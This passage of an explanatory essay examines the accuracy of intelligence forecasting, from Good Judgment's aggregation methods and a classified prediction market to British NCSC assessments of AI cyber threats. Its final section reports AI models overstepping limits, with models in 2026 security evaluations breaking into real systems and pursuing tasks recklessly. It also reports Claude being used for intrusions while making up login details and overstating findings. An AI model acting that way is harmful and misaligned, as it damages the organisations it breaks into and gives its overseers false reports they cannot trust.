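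Skill explains part of this. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants and found that accurate forecasters tended to stay accurate and scored higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. Effort also mattered, as superforecasters made an average of 7.8 predictions on each question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. The project had no comparison group of equally good forecasters who stayed in ordinary teams without the superforecaster title, so it could not separate the effect of talent from the effects of skilled teammates and higher expectations. Tetlock and colleagues said they planned experiments on this.

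### Combining the forecasts

The largest gain came from arithmetic. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe the project's most successful method. It converts each probability to odds, so that 80% becomes 4 to 1. It then takes a weighted geometric mean, in which recent forecasts count for more than old ones, and people with good records or who put in more effort count for more than others. Finally, it raises the result to a power:

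group odds = (o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × o₃^w₃ × …)ᵃ

Here each o is one person's odds, the weights w add up to 1, and the project estimated a from earlier data.

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 50%, 80% and 90%, which average 73%. The corresponding odds are 1, 4 and 9 to 1. If the third person has the best record and counts double, the weighted geometric mean of the odds is the fourth root of 1 × 4 × 9 × 9, or about 4.2 to 1, which is a probability of 81%. Squaring these odds (a = 2) gives 18 to 1, or 95%. Compared with the simple average, this final forecast improves the Brier score from 0.071 to 0.003 if the event happens, but worsens it from 0.54 to 0.90 if it does not.

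A forecast of 95% can be reasonable when three opinions average 73%, because people in a crowd often know different things. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each reads a different, independent report that justifies moving to 80%. Their average is 80%, but someone who had read both reports would multiply the odds, as Bayes' rule requires, and get 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. Setting a to 2 gives the same answer. If both forecasters had read the same report, 80% would be correct and a should be 1. The right value of a depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

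This also explains why the push hardly helped superforecasters, who already shared what they knew. Tetlock said that in many cases it brought the mass of ordinary forecasters almost level with them. The final step uses the same formula that Mandel and Barnes later applied to the Canadian forecasts. They used it to correct the caution of individual analysts, whereas Good Judgment used it mainly to recover information that averaging had hidden.

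Tetlock and colleagues estimated the gain from each part of the method:

| Part of the method | Compared with | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and keeping better forecasters | Forecasters in the rival programmes | 10% |
| Training | No training | 10% |
| Teams or prediction markets | Working alone | 10% |
| Weighting and pushing the average | Simple average | 35% |

Combined, the project's best methods were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. An agency could copy the most valuable step without retraining anyone if several analysts recorded a probability for the same question.

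### The claim that amateurs beat analysts by 30%

None of these gains was measured against intelligence analysts. That comparison depends on a prediction market, now closed, that American intelligence agencies ran on a classified network. Analysts used points, not money, to buy and sell shares in outcomes, and the price of a share served as the group's probability of that outcome.

The 30% figure first appeared in a Washington Post column by David Ignatius on 1 November 2013. He cited a project participant who reported that the top forecasters had "performed about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts" who had access to intercepts and other secret data. An unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues later provided data supporting a similar figure. They compared forecasts on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early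 summer 2014, and found Good Judgment's best method 34.7% more accurate than the classified market.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, executives of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, note that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius wrote his column. His figure therefore cannot be based on the full comparison, and they do not know where it came from.

The research consultancy Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, looked more closely at what Goldstein's team had compared. Its account and the company's together give this picture:

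| Good Judgment's forecasts | Result against the classified market |
|---|---|
| Best method: survey forecasts, weighted and pushed | 34.7% more accurate |
| Its own prediction market | About equally accurate |
| Simple average of its forecasters | Notably less accurate |
| Superforecasters alone | Not compared |
| Individual superforecasters against individual analysts | Not compared |

The winning method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as some superforecasters. Goldstein's team picked it after the results were in, although several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it. The 34.7% is therefore the lead of one group with a very good formula over another group with a thinly traded market. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) suggest that the formula matters a great deal. Their participants stated a probability before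 every trade, and those statements, once combined by algorithms like Good Judgment's, were at least as accurate as the market's prices, which came from the same people with the same information.

The fairest comparison in the table is between the two markets, which roughly tied. That is still remarkable, because volunteers with public sources kept pace with professionals who had secret ones. It suggests that secret information added little on these questions, but it does not show that analysts are no better than amateurs in their own fields. Christian Ruhl, who has co-written a paper on government forecasting, made this point in reply to Arb. Analysts specialise, and the market let them trade on anything, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been guessing the price of the rouble. Classified markets also have few traders, which makes their prices less reliable.

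Good Judgment sells forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the claim, but its executives admit that their website added to the confusion and confirm that no data compare superforecasters directly with the classified market. Their closest evidence is indirect. In the fourth season, a market made up only of superforecasters did about as well as the method that had beaten the analysts a year earlier. It is reasonable to infer that superforecasters would have beaten the classified market too, though the questions and the year were different. Some of the project's own researchers went further in a 2017 paper, describing Goldstein's result as superforecasters beating analysts by roughly 30%.

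Arb also searched for other studies that compared skilled generalist forecasters with experts, and found surprisingly few. In the one it considered best, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%.

### The classified market and the written reports

Analysts normally give officials written reports, and Stastny and Lehner compared the market with those. They drew 99 questions from 41 classified reports, posted them on the market, and compared its same-day price for each question with the probability that experienced readers inferred from the report. The average gap between forecast and outcome was 0.302 for the market and 0.416 for the reports.

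The market had an advantage because its questions went up between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out, and traders knew what had happened in between. Stastny and Lehner checked in two ways whether this explained the market's lead. If it did, the lead should have grown with the delay, but it shrank from 0.170 for the shortest delays to 0.017 for the longest. They also asked the readers to say what each report implied in light of current events, which reduced the reports' error only to 0.394.

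In the 2019 reanalysis, Mandel compared the market with the five readers' own forecasts, going beyond the complaint that the readers had mixed their own views into their interpretations of the reports.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Readers' own, after reading the report | 0.150 |
| Classified market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |

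Analysts working alone were as accurate as the prediction market before they read the reports. They were slightly more accurate afterward, though chance could explain that difference. If individual analysts can match the market, the fact that it was more accurate than the reports is poor evidence for the wisdom of crowds.

In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) defend the readers. They argue that anyone's forecast of Toronto's monthly temperatures will correlate with a weather website's forecast because both follow the seasons. To isolate bias, they compared each reader's inferences with other readers' personal views, which could not have influenced them. The average correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 for the reader's own views. From this difference, they estimate that bias accounts for about 12% of the variation in the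 inferred probabilities. They add that they meant to measure the reports as readers understood them, so reader bias would help explain the poor scores without invalidating them.

Their reply deals well with the charge of bias but doesn't refute Mandel's other finding. The professionals' own forecasts did as well as the market, but the forecasts they inferred from the reports did badly. In 37 cases, a reader changed their own forecast in the opposite direction from the one the report seemed to predict, and 32 of those changes made it more accurate. The analysis in the reports evidently contained useful information that the reports' forecasts did not convey.

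The market's score was not impressive either. Only 18 of the 99 events happened, so someone who gave every question 18% would have scored about 0.15, and someone who gave every question 0% would have scored 0.18. These comparisons are rough because Mandel's averages count a question once for each reader who answered it. Nobody could have known the 18% figure in advance, but a trader who assumed that most of the dramatic events in intelligence reports never occur would have done about as well as the market. The market's prices were too high through most of the range. Events priced between 60% and 80%, for example, happened only 27% of the time.

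### Why the Canadian analysts scored so well

Brier scores are not a sound basis for ranking the Canadian analysts, the superforecasters and the classified market, because the three groups answered different questions. The analysts scored 0.074, which is better than the superforecasters' 0.093 in the data that Friedman and colleagues used and far better than the classified market's score.

The Canadian analysts worded their own forecasts, and the researchers scored only those with clear wording and a clear outcome. In the tournament, the agencies set the questions, and volunteers could only choose which ones to answer. Stastny and Lehner thought their set of questions was particularly challenging. The American questions were therefore probably harder than the Canadian ones.

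The studies also scored the Canadian analysts on what they meant, but the American reports only on how readers interpreted them. The five readers' results suggest how much accuracy can be lost in interpretation. Question difficulty and this loss of meaning could together explain most of the gap between the two countries, even if the analysts were equally able, although no study can show how much each contributes.

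These findings are therefore consistent. Analysts can forecast well when they record the probabilities they mean, as the Canadians did, and groups of volunteers can do well on set questions when someone combines their forecasts skilfully. Whether either group would outperform the other on equal terms remains open. Mandel has described an experiment that would settle this, in which analysts would answer a set of questions by their usual methods, some with the official probability terms and some with numbers, while the same questions ran on a prediction market. He says it would be easy in principle, but the agencies rarely create the opportunity.

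### What the tournaments leave out

The tournament's results apply most securely to questions like its own, which closed after about three months and had answers anyone could check. Many intelligence questions concern a rival's intentions, the effect of a policy, or events several years away. A few of the tournament's questions were conditional, but most asked only whether something would happen by a given date. Tetlock also acknowledged that the project had not shown that superforecasters could reliably beat large financial markets.

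The project's scores also show little about how well its forecasters judge rare events, because the roughly 500 questions they answered over four years were too few to include many events with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Even a good method can score badly when something surprising happens. On 1 September 2011, in the first season, forecasters were asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their figure as the weeks passed quietly. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams averaged a score of 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. The trained teams had reasoned sensibly, and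 one such question is not enough to tell whether 20% was too low.

IARPA later ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which combined human forecasters with machine models. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, which analysed two seasons of tournament data, found that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate and that intelligence tests help to identify them beforehand. It also found that researchers can identify skill better if they allow for how close to the deadline each forecast was made. Another IARPA programme, Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings, covered questions about what would have happened if circumstances had been different, which the first tournament had mostly avoided.

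The newest competitors are AI models. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that they had caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, which puts the same questions to people and machines. *The copier line* recounts Good Judgment's objection that the human scores came from a single survey in July 2024, while the models had kept improving. One model's answers also had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been given, so it may have been repeating the market's forecasts on those questions instead of making its own.

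## Why agencies did not adopt routine scoring

By 2015 American intelligence agencies had paid for a tournament that showed how to get accurate forecasts from groups, and they were running a classified prediction market. Five years later the market had closed, and analysts were still writing their forecasts in words, which hardly anyone scored. In the 1970s the agencies had also tried Bayes' rule and printed percentages, then let both lapse.

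### Bayes' rule and percentages in the 1970s

The CIA's interest in Bayes' rule came from psychologists, who had been comparing people's intuitive judgments with the answers from probability theory. *Theorem for Prediction* describes how the agency's Office of Current Intelligence borrowed from those experiments in the summer of 1967 to build a mathematical simulation of forecasting in a crisis. In 1972 the former analyst Jack Zlotnick argued in *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* that people judge single pieces of evidence better than they draw conclusions from a whole body of it, so analysts should judge each piece and leave the conclusion to arithmetic. He did not expect the method to replace other kinds of analysis.

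Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, in the same issue of the agency's journal, compared Bayesian and conventional methods on a real warning problem. In August 1969 analysts had to judge whether the Soviet Union would try to destroy China's young nuclear programme within a month. By June 1975 the CIA had a handbook of Bayesian analysis, which reported that it was "relatively easy" to get analysts to switch from words to numbers. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* described work on the Middle East and argued that intelligence was becoming harder mainly because analysts had so much more information to absorb.

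Pressure for numbers also came from readers, especially in the Pentagon. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces it to a June 1973 memorandum by Andrew Marshall, who chaired a White House committee on intelligence and called the existing ways of conveying uncertainty unsatisfactory. An intelligence official replied that people had discussed the matter for more than ten years, with unimpressive results. *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (Marchio, 2026) adds that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) offered in 1974 to lead a joint group on the problem, but the Director of Central Intelligence, William Colby, answered that he did not want to set up a new mechanism. The CIA's own contribution was to test forecasting procedures that industrial and consulting firms used, including explicit probabilities from experts, according to its declassified memorandum *Stating Uncertainties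 in Intelligence Estimates*.

In January 1976 the DIA, on its own, began putting a percentage on each judgment in some of its reports, along with a letter from A to C for the analysts' confidence in their sources. It then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages and few liked the letters, so in July the DIA dropped the letters and began putting percentages on every major judgment in its intelligence notices. Readers found the percentages most useful for current events and less useful for longer-range estimates.

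The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably survived in some form for another two years. Marchio found no document explaining why it ended, but he gives most weight to the departure of its supporters. Marshall's committee disappeared in 1976. Robert Ellsworth, the Deputy Secretary of Defense who had pressed hardest for numbers, left in January 1977, and the DIA's director, Samuel Wilson, left seven months later. Other readers had shown little interest. In a study from April 1977, none of the 97 producers and consumers of intelligence interviewed mentioned the numerical scales as an example to follow. This is consistent with the DIA's survey, because only 17% of the agency's readers replied to it, and the keenest were probably the most likely to do so.

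Don Mathis, who wrote some of the notices, told Marchio that the percentages did not always work well, partly because analysts had too little training and partly because the DIA did not consistently track whether the judgments were accurate. The lack of tracking seems the more serious problem. Several analysts in the trial worried that a percentage made a hunch look more precise than it was, and a consistent record of outcomes could have shown whether they were right. A DIA memorandum shows that by 2015 the agency was telling its analysts not to use percentages at all.

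Some estimates still used numbers. A 1983 estimate of the Soviet space programme defined five levels of likelihood, from under 10% to over 90%, and at least four estimates between 1992 and 1994 gave odds for key judgments. In each case the use of numbers depended on the people writing the estimate, and no office collected the results.

### Two American markets

*The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, by one of the project's designers, dates the next attempt to May 2001, when the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, asked for proposals to test prediction markets on problems it cared about. One winning team planned a market on political events. In July 2003 legislators discovered that traders might bet on terrorist attacks. OODA Loop (2003) reports that Senator Ron Wyden was among the critics and called the plan "grotesque". The Pentagon dropped it almost at once, so nobody learned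 whether it would have worked.

IARPA and the Director of National Intelligence's office launched a classified prediction market in 2010 that used points, stayed out of public view and ran for ten years. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on it. One interviewee estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the market only ten to twenty times in that time. The interviewees knew of no attempt to use forecasts from polls like Good Judgment's in finished reports, although the agencies did circulate Good Judgment's training module.

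The market's sponsors needed a permanent owner who would bring its forecasts into regular analysis. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was not their job, because the agency exists to develop new methods. The market ended when its funding ran out in 2020.

Outside the agencies, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology set up a public platform called Foretell. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), it crowdsourced forecasts of technological competition between America and China. A public platform can recruit more widely than a classified one, but its forecasts reach an intelligence report only if an analyst chooses to look at them.

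### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The British government started its own forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Economist reported that in its first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. About 200 took part regularly each month. Forecasters chose from 30 to 40 open questions, such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date, and could use only public information. The site ranked forecasters by accuracy.

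A former British intelligence officer explains in Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* that the tournament was specifically meant to improve long-range forecasts on subjects that the crisis of the day pushes aside. Forecasters can comment on one another's reasoning and attend seminars on the topics. The design addresses several problems that American forecasters had faced. Forecasters are anonymous, which protects those who get things wrong, and the tournament uses public information, so allies and officials without high clearances can join.

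The government does not publish Cosmic Bazaar's results. The participation figures come from the first year, and the former officer, writing after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, still thought it too early to judge the tournament's impact. Outsiders cannot tell how accurate the forecasters are, whether their forecasts have changed any official assessment, or how active the site is in 2026. Cosmic Bazaar shows that a government can score hundreds of officials without widespread resistance, but it scores the forecasts they make on a separate website, not the assessments they write for ministers.

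The same Economist article, reposted in *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'*, reported that the Czech Republic was running public forecasting tournaments with several of its agencies and that another, unnamed European government had run a classified one. At the time, American intelligence agencies had no active tournaments, though the Pentagon still had some.

### What insiders blame

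Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022 about why the American programmes had so little effect. The interviewees, who included analysts, an ambassador and a national security adviser, all knew the programmes at first hand. The researchers sorted the answers under five explanations they had drawn up beforehand, and one person's answers could count towards several.

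| Obstacle | Interviewees who raised it, out of 25 | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 | Using the forecasts does nothing for an analyst's career, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 14 | Decision-makers cannot act on a bare probability |
| Doubts about accuracy | 12 | Analysts and officials did not know the track record |
| Difficulty of use | 2 | Busy analysts had no time to learn another platform |
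| Lack of transparency | 2 | Readers distrust a method they cannot follow |

The gap between the first three obstacles and the last two is large, but the order of the first three depends on the answers of one to three people. The main question was how to make new forecasting programmes permanent, so the researchers inferred many of the causes from the remedies people suggested. Most interviewees came through contacts in the forecasting world and may have viewed the programmes more favourably than the average analyst would.

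"Bureaucratic politics" covers at least three different problems, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

#### Fear of being scored

One interviewee thought numerical forecasts would alarm mid-level officials because the forecasts "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate." The interviewee was speculating about other people, but other sources support the claim. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study of IARPA's tournament, reports that analysts could be reluctant to give numbers that someone could score, and that anonymity made them more willing. The Canadian analysts Dhami describes had the same worry about their managers.

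Thousands of American analysts volunteered to be scored on the classified market, and one interviewee said many did so because they enjoyed it. Analysts seem to fear what a manager might do with their scores more than being scored.

#### Blame for misses and safety in vagueness

Agencies promote analysts for mastering accepted analytic practice, not for being right, according to *The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), an article by a CIA analyst. Outcomes matter mainly after a disaster. In 1983 the CIA's director, William Casey, set up a panel to study the judgments that preceded major surprises. It found that the worst estimates had offered a single forecast based on the assumption that things would go on as before. Because the panel studied only surprises, it could not show how often that assumption had been correct.

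Reviews that start from failures penalise clear forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated analyst makes a hundred forecasts at 90%, ten will fail, and the review will examine those ten and none of the ninety successes. If a colleague writes "could" a hundred times, the review will find no failed forecasts. Lehner and colleagues suspect that such wording also misleads the analysts who use it, because they remember "may occur" as "probable" when the event happens and as "improbable" when it doesn't. In Tetlock's research on political experts, even people who had given numbers remembered them as 10 to 15 points closer to the actual outcome than they were.

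Tetlock and Mellers argued in 2011 that overseers push agencies from one error to the opposite one. Critics blamed the agencies for missing the attacks of September 2001, and then for wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An agency that does not score its judgments cannot show that it has corrected one error without creating the other, so Tetlock and Mellers wanted measures of accuracy that all sides would accept in advance.

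#### Managers and senior experts

A prediction market gives a junior analyst's forecast the same standing as a senior analyst's, and an interviewee called crowd forecasting "disruptive" for that reason. Ciocca and colleagues attribute the lack of adoption to resistance from people who feared for their careers or for the hierarchy of subject experts. Tetlock has suggested that American forecasting tournaments stopped because they showed how inaccurate experienced professionals could be.

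Managers may have seen scoring as a threat to their reputations, but this explanation has the weakest support. Ciocca and colleagues, like Tetlock, wanted the programmes to continue, so they may not be impartial, and nobody has named a manager who closed one to protect a reputation. Indifference could have produced the same result. In the 1970s a CIA employee took a course on probability and found no support at the office for using any of it in political analysis. This shows that managers weren't interested, but not that they felt threatened.

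#### No owner and no budget

The classified market lapsed because no office would run it after the research ended. Officials in defence procurement call the gap between a successful trial and a funded programme the "valley of death". One interviewee said that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible", and two others pointed out that no agency has the job of introducing analytic tools across the whole intelligence community.

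Many interviewees thought the solution was a senior "champion" who would demand the forecasts and find the money. The DIA's experience shows the risk of relying on one. Its trial had the support of the agency's director and the Deputy Secretary of Defense, and the use of percentages faded within about two years of their leaving. The yearly reviews of analysts' wording that Congress ordered in 2004 suggest that a legal duty lasts longer, and one interviewee thought that only mandated work gets done. Samotin and colleagues asked whether analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, and 60% said yes. Opponents expected analysts to treat the rule as a formality.

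#### Readers who want an explanation

Some officials found the probabilities of little use. One interviewee argued that most major decisions do not depend on whether an event has a 20% or 40% chance, and another thought the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful." A third said that readers struggled with a probability when they were not given the reasoning behind it, and the market and the tournament did not systematically provide that reasoning.

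The claim about 20% and 40% is too broad. Ciocca and colleagues give the example of a report that the risk of war with China has risen from 10% to 20%, which could well lead a president to strengthen deterrence or open talks. The complaint about missing reasons is much stronger, but it applies more to markets than to scoring, because an analyst can write a full explanation and put a number at the end, as the DIA's analysts did in 1976.

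Officials and analysts also doubted that the forecasts were any good. One analyst who ignored the market had assumed its users were "people who were bored" and had no real work to do. The market's advantage over written reports was less impressive than its supporters believed, so Samotin and colleagues are only partly right to blame such doubts on a failure to publicise the results.

### Objections of principle

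Analysts also give reasons for not scoring that are unrelated to careers or budgets. Lehner and colleagues collected the reasons they heard most often, some of which are valid.

The best-known objection to scoring is that a warning can prevent the event it forecasts. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 60%, and the government reinforces the border, which deters the enemy. The analyst was right and useful, but gets a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Lehner and colleagues saw no sign of this effect in their ten documents, and Bobby W. also expects such cases to be exceptions. But governments are most likely to act on the gravest warnings, so the few distorted scores could include the most important ones. That is a good reason to separately score the warnings that governments act on, as Lehner and colleagues propose.

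Analysts also told Lehner and colleagues that scoring would discourage early warnings, which must often go out while an event is still unlikely. This is a misunderstanding, because an analyst who warns of ten different dangers, each at 10%, is well calibrated if only one of them happens.

A more practical objection is that easy questions will crowd out important ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo for the administration that took office in 2025, concedes that IARPA's tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and settle, at the expense of relevance to policy. It proposes that officials who will use the forecasts help write the questions. Interviewees suggested drawing questions from the National Security Strategy or from requests by the National Security Council.

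The objection is weaker when agencies score the reports analysts already write. The Canadian division wrote about what its government wanted to know, and its forecasts on important subjects were as accurate as the rest. But the danger returns if scores decide promotions. A perfectly calibrated analyst who makes only 95% forecasts can expect a Brier score of about 0.05, while an equally well-calibrated colleague who makes only 70% forecasts can expect a worse score of 0.21. Bobby W. wants analysts to review their own calibration and the results to influence both training and careers. Training is the safer use, since analysts on different desks rarely answer the same questions.

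The most fundamental objection is that giving policymakers insight is different from predicting events. Bobby W. borrows a comparison from Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, in which analysts are good at writing scouting reports on the opposing team but policymakers want to know the final score. The article argues that analysts forecast well when present trends continue, but that no technique can predict when a trend will break. It therefore recommends that analysts spend more effort on explaining what drives events, describing several possible futures, and identifying the signs that would show which one is coming.

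This is good advice, but analysts who follow it still need to score their forecasts. Someone who describes three futures and says which is most likely has made a forecast, and so has someone who names a sign that should appear first. Bobby W. accepts this, and says that analysts who fill their forecasts with "weasel words" are skirting their duties.

Many analysts would still prefer careful reviews of individual reports to any kind of score. Lehner and colleagues agree that a review is the right way to find out why one forecast failed, but they doubt that reviews alone teach a profession what works. Psychotherapy helps patients, for example, but its success does not correlate with the therapist's method, training or experience, which therapists value most. Police investigators are confident that they can spot a liar but do no better than untrained students. When an official asks why anyone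 should trust the next estimate after the last one was wrong, an agency can't answer with a review, but it can with a record showing that events it said would "almost certainly" happen did so about 90% of the time.

### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

The Federation of American Scientists asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to resume crowd forecasting, with a research centre such as MITRE or RAND running a pilot. It blamed "internal politics" for the earlier failures and advised the office to present forecasting as an addition to ordinary analysis rather than a replacement for it.

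RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, took that approach further on 11 May 2026 with *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026). The paper recommends adding probabilistic reasoning, numerical statements of uncertainty and carefully structured questions to methods analysts already know, such as scenario planning and "red team" analysis, under the existing directives and without a new system.

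The proposal avoids many of the problems that made earlier programmes fail. It does not make a crowd compete with the experts, and it does not require an office to adopt a separate prediction market. But it ties forecasting to structured techniques, and the best-tested of these, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, has not made analysts more accurate. An agency could also follow the advice, write better questions and clearer odds, and still never compare those odds with what happened, as the DIA did in 1976.

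No American or allied agency has publicly announced since the start of 2025 that it routinely scores the forecasts in its reports. Bobby W. wrote in 2019 that many American agencies were reviewing their reports for accuracy, but Mandel and Irwin found in 2021 that most intelligence organisations did not track accuracy. Britain's 2025 official guidance covers how to word a judgment, and the German proposal to start from base rates came from a methodology lab.

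## How governments judge AI threats, and how their judgments have held up

Most intelligence reports stay secret, so outsiders cannot score them. Britain's work on AI is a partial exception. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published assessments of how AI will change cyber attacks in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. The NCSC draws on classified intelligence as well as open sources, and words its judgments using the probability yardstick, the official table of likelihood terms. Tech Monitor quotes the minister Pat McFadden describing the 2025 text as a declassified intelligence assessment. The period covered by the January 2024 text is over, and on one reading the May 2025 text's period ends this month, so there is enough to attempt a score.

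### Three assessments side by side

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered about the next two years. The agency expected AI to help attackers most with researching targets and with social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, for example with a convincing fake email. It expected AI to help less with writing malicious software or moving through a network after a break-in, and thought both would still need human experts.

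By May 2025, when it published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC had shifted its attention to software flaws. It thought the most significant development would be AI that helps attackers find flaws and write code to exploit them. Attackers were already exploiting newly disclosed flaws within days, and the agency expected AI to shorten that time further.

The latest assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028 and accompanied the agency's annual review on 3 November 2026. *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026) summarises the assessment's main judgments, and *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the review's judgments.

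| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Next two years, "to 2025" | "To 2027" | "By 2028" |
| Overall effect | Almost certain: more attacks, with more impact | Almost certain: more frequent and intense threats | Highly likely: attackers use AI to gain scale and efficiency |
| Old or new methods | Better versions of existing methods (no likelihood given) | Highly likely: better versions of existing methods, not new kinds of attack | Mainly faster and larger use of existing methods |
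| Automation | Malware and exploits still need human experts | Unlikely: fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Attackers mostly will not hand whole attacks to autonomous systems |
| Who benefits | Highly likely: only well-resourced experts make sophisticated use of AI | In the near term, only highly capable states reach its full potential | Highly likely: China, Russia and other states use AI routinely |
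| Critical infrastructure | No judgment | Realistic possibility: critical systems become more vulnerable, if defences do not improve fast enough | Highly likely: a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware |

The agency's view of how attacks would change hardly moved. In all three years it expected faster and more numerous versions of familiar attacks, with people still running the serious ones. Its view of critical infrastructure changed much more, going in eighteen months from a conditional judgment of just under even odds to one of 80–90%. That may well be a sensible response to what AI models learned to do in between. But one judgment is about infrastructure becoming more vulnerable and the other is about it suffering a ransomware attack, so comparing them doesn't show how far the agency changed its mind.

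The judgment about states is less informative than it looks. The NCSC had already written in 2024 that attackers of every type, including states, were using AI. The 2026 judgment adds only the undefined word "routinely" and gives the claim a lower probability than "almost certain". Its score in 2028 would probably depend on how the scorer defines "routinely".

### What the words commit the agency to

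The NCSC says it uses the yardstick for every assessment, judgment or prediction. The table counts every use of the terms in the two earlier texts, except those in the note that introduces the yardstick.

| Term | January 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 9 | 19 |
| Highly likely | 6 | 10 |
| Likely | 4 | 5 |
| Realistic possibility | 3 | 2 |
| Unlikely | 1 | 1 |
| Highly unlikely | 0 | 0 |
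| Remote chance | 0 | 1 |

Almost half the terms are "almost certain", and most of those sentences predict that something will increase, improve or continue. One of them, that organisations using AI will almost certainly need to keep its security up to date, is closer to advice. The reports that Lehner and colleagues scored had the same tendency. Readers could learn most from the "unlikely" judgments, because in those the agency ruled something out, though only provisionally.

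Some forecasts carry no probability term. In May 2025 the NCSC judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely", which on the yardstick means about 25–35%, but also said that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop." These statements conflict, because a 30% chance that attacks will run without people implies a 30% chance that skilled attackers will not need to stay involved. A reader who remembers only the second statement will be more reassured than the first justifies. Neither statement gives a level of analytic confidence, so the reader also can't tell which judgments rest on secret reporting and which on general reasoning.

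The NCSC's January 2024 assessment also assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" and advised keeping that assumption under review. Stating the assumption was honest, but it made every judgment conditional on there being no breakthrough, and the NCSC didn't say how likely that was. Suppose the agency put the chance of advanced attacks at 30% without a breakthrough and 90% with one, and the chance of a breakthrough at 10%. The overall chance of advanced attacks would then be 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 90% = 36%, which falls in the gap between "unlikely" and "realistic possibility". Ministers need the overall figure because they can't choose whether a breakthrough happens.

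The assumption also makes failed forecasts easy to excuse, because any failure could be attributed to a breakthrough. The glossary defines transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, and people can argue for years about whether the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 meet that definition.

In 2025 the agency dropped the assumption and wrote instead that "Technical surprise is likely." This is more useful to readers because it warns them that the other judgments may be wrong. But it is hard to score, because the agency did not define a surprise and because a surprise would affect some judgments more than others. It would hardly change the forecast that attacks will get faster, but it would most probably raise the chance of fully automated attacks. The agency did not say whether its judgment that such attacks were "unlikely" already allowed for that.

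### The intrusions of 2025 and 2026

AI companies soon began to report cases that test these judgments. In August 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, described a criminal who had used the model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money for it. That November it reported a spying campaign by a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to target about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and stepped in for a handful of decisions. Claude sometimes made up login details or overstated what it had found, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully automating such attacks.

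Later cases involved no attacker. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such break-ins. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly.

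According to Martin, in most of the cases across the four companies, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. So the work was not especially difficult, though the models did it without a person directing each step.

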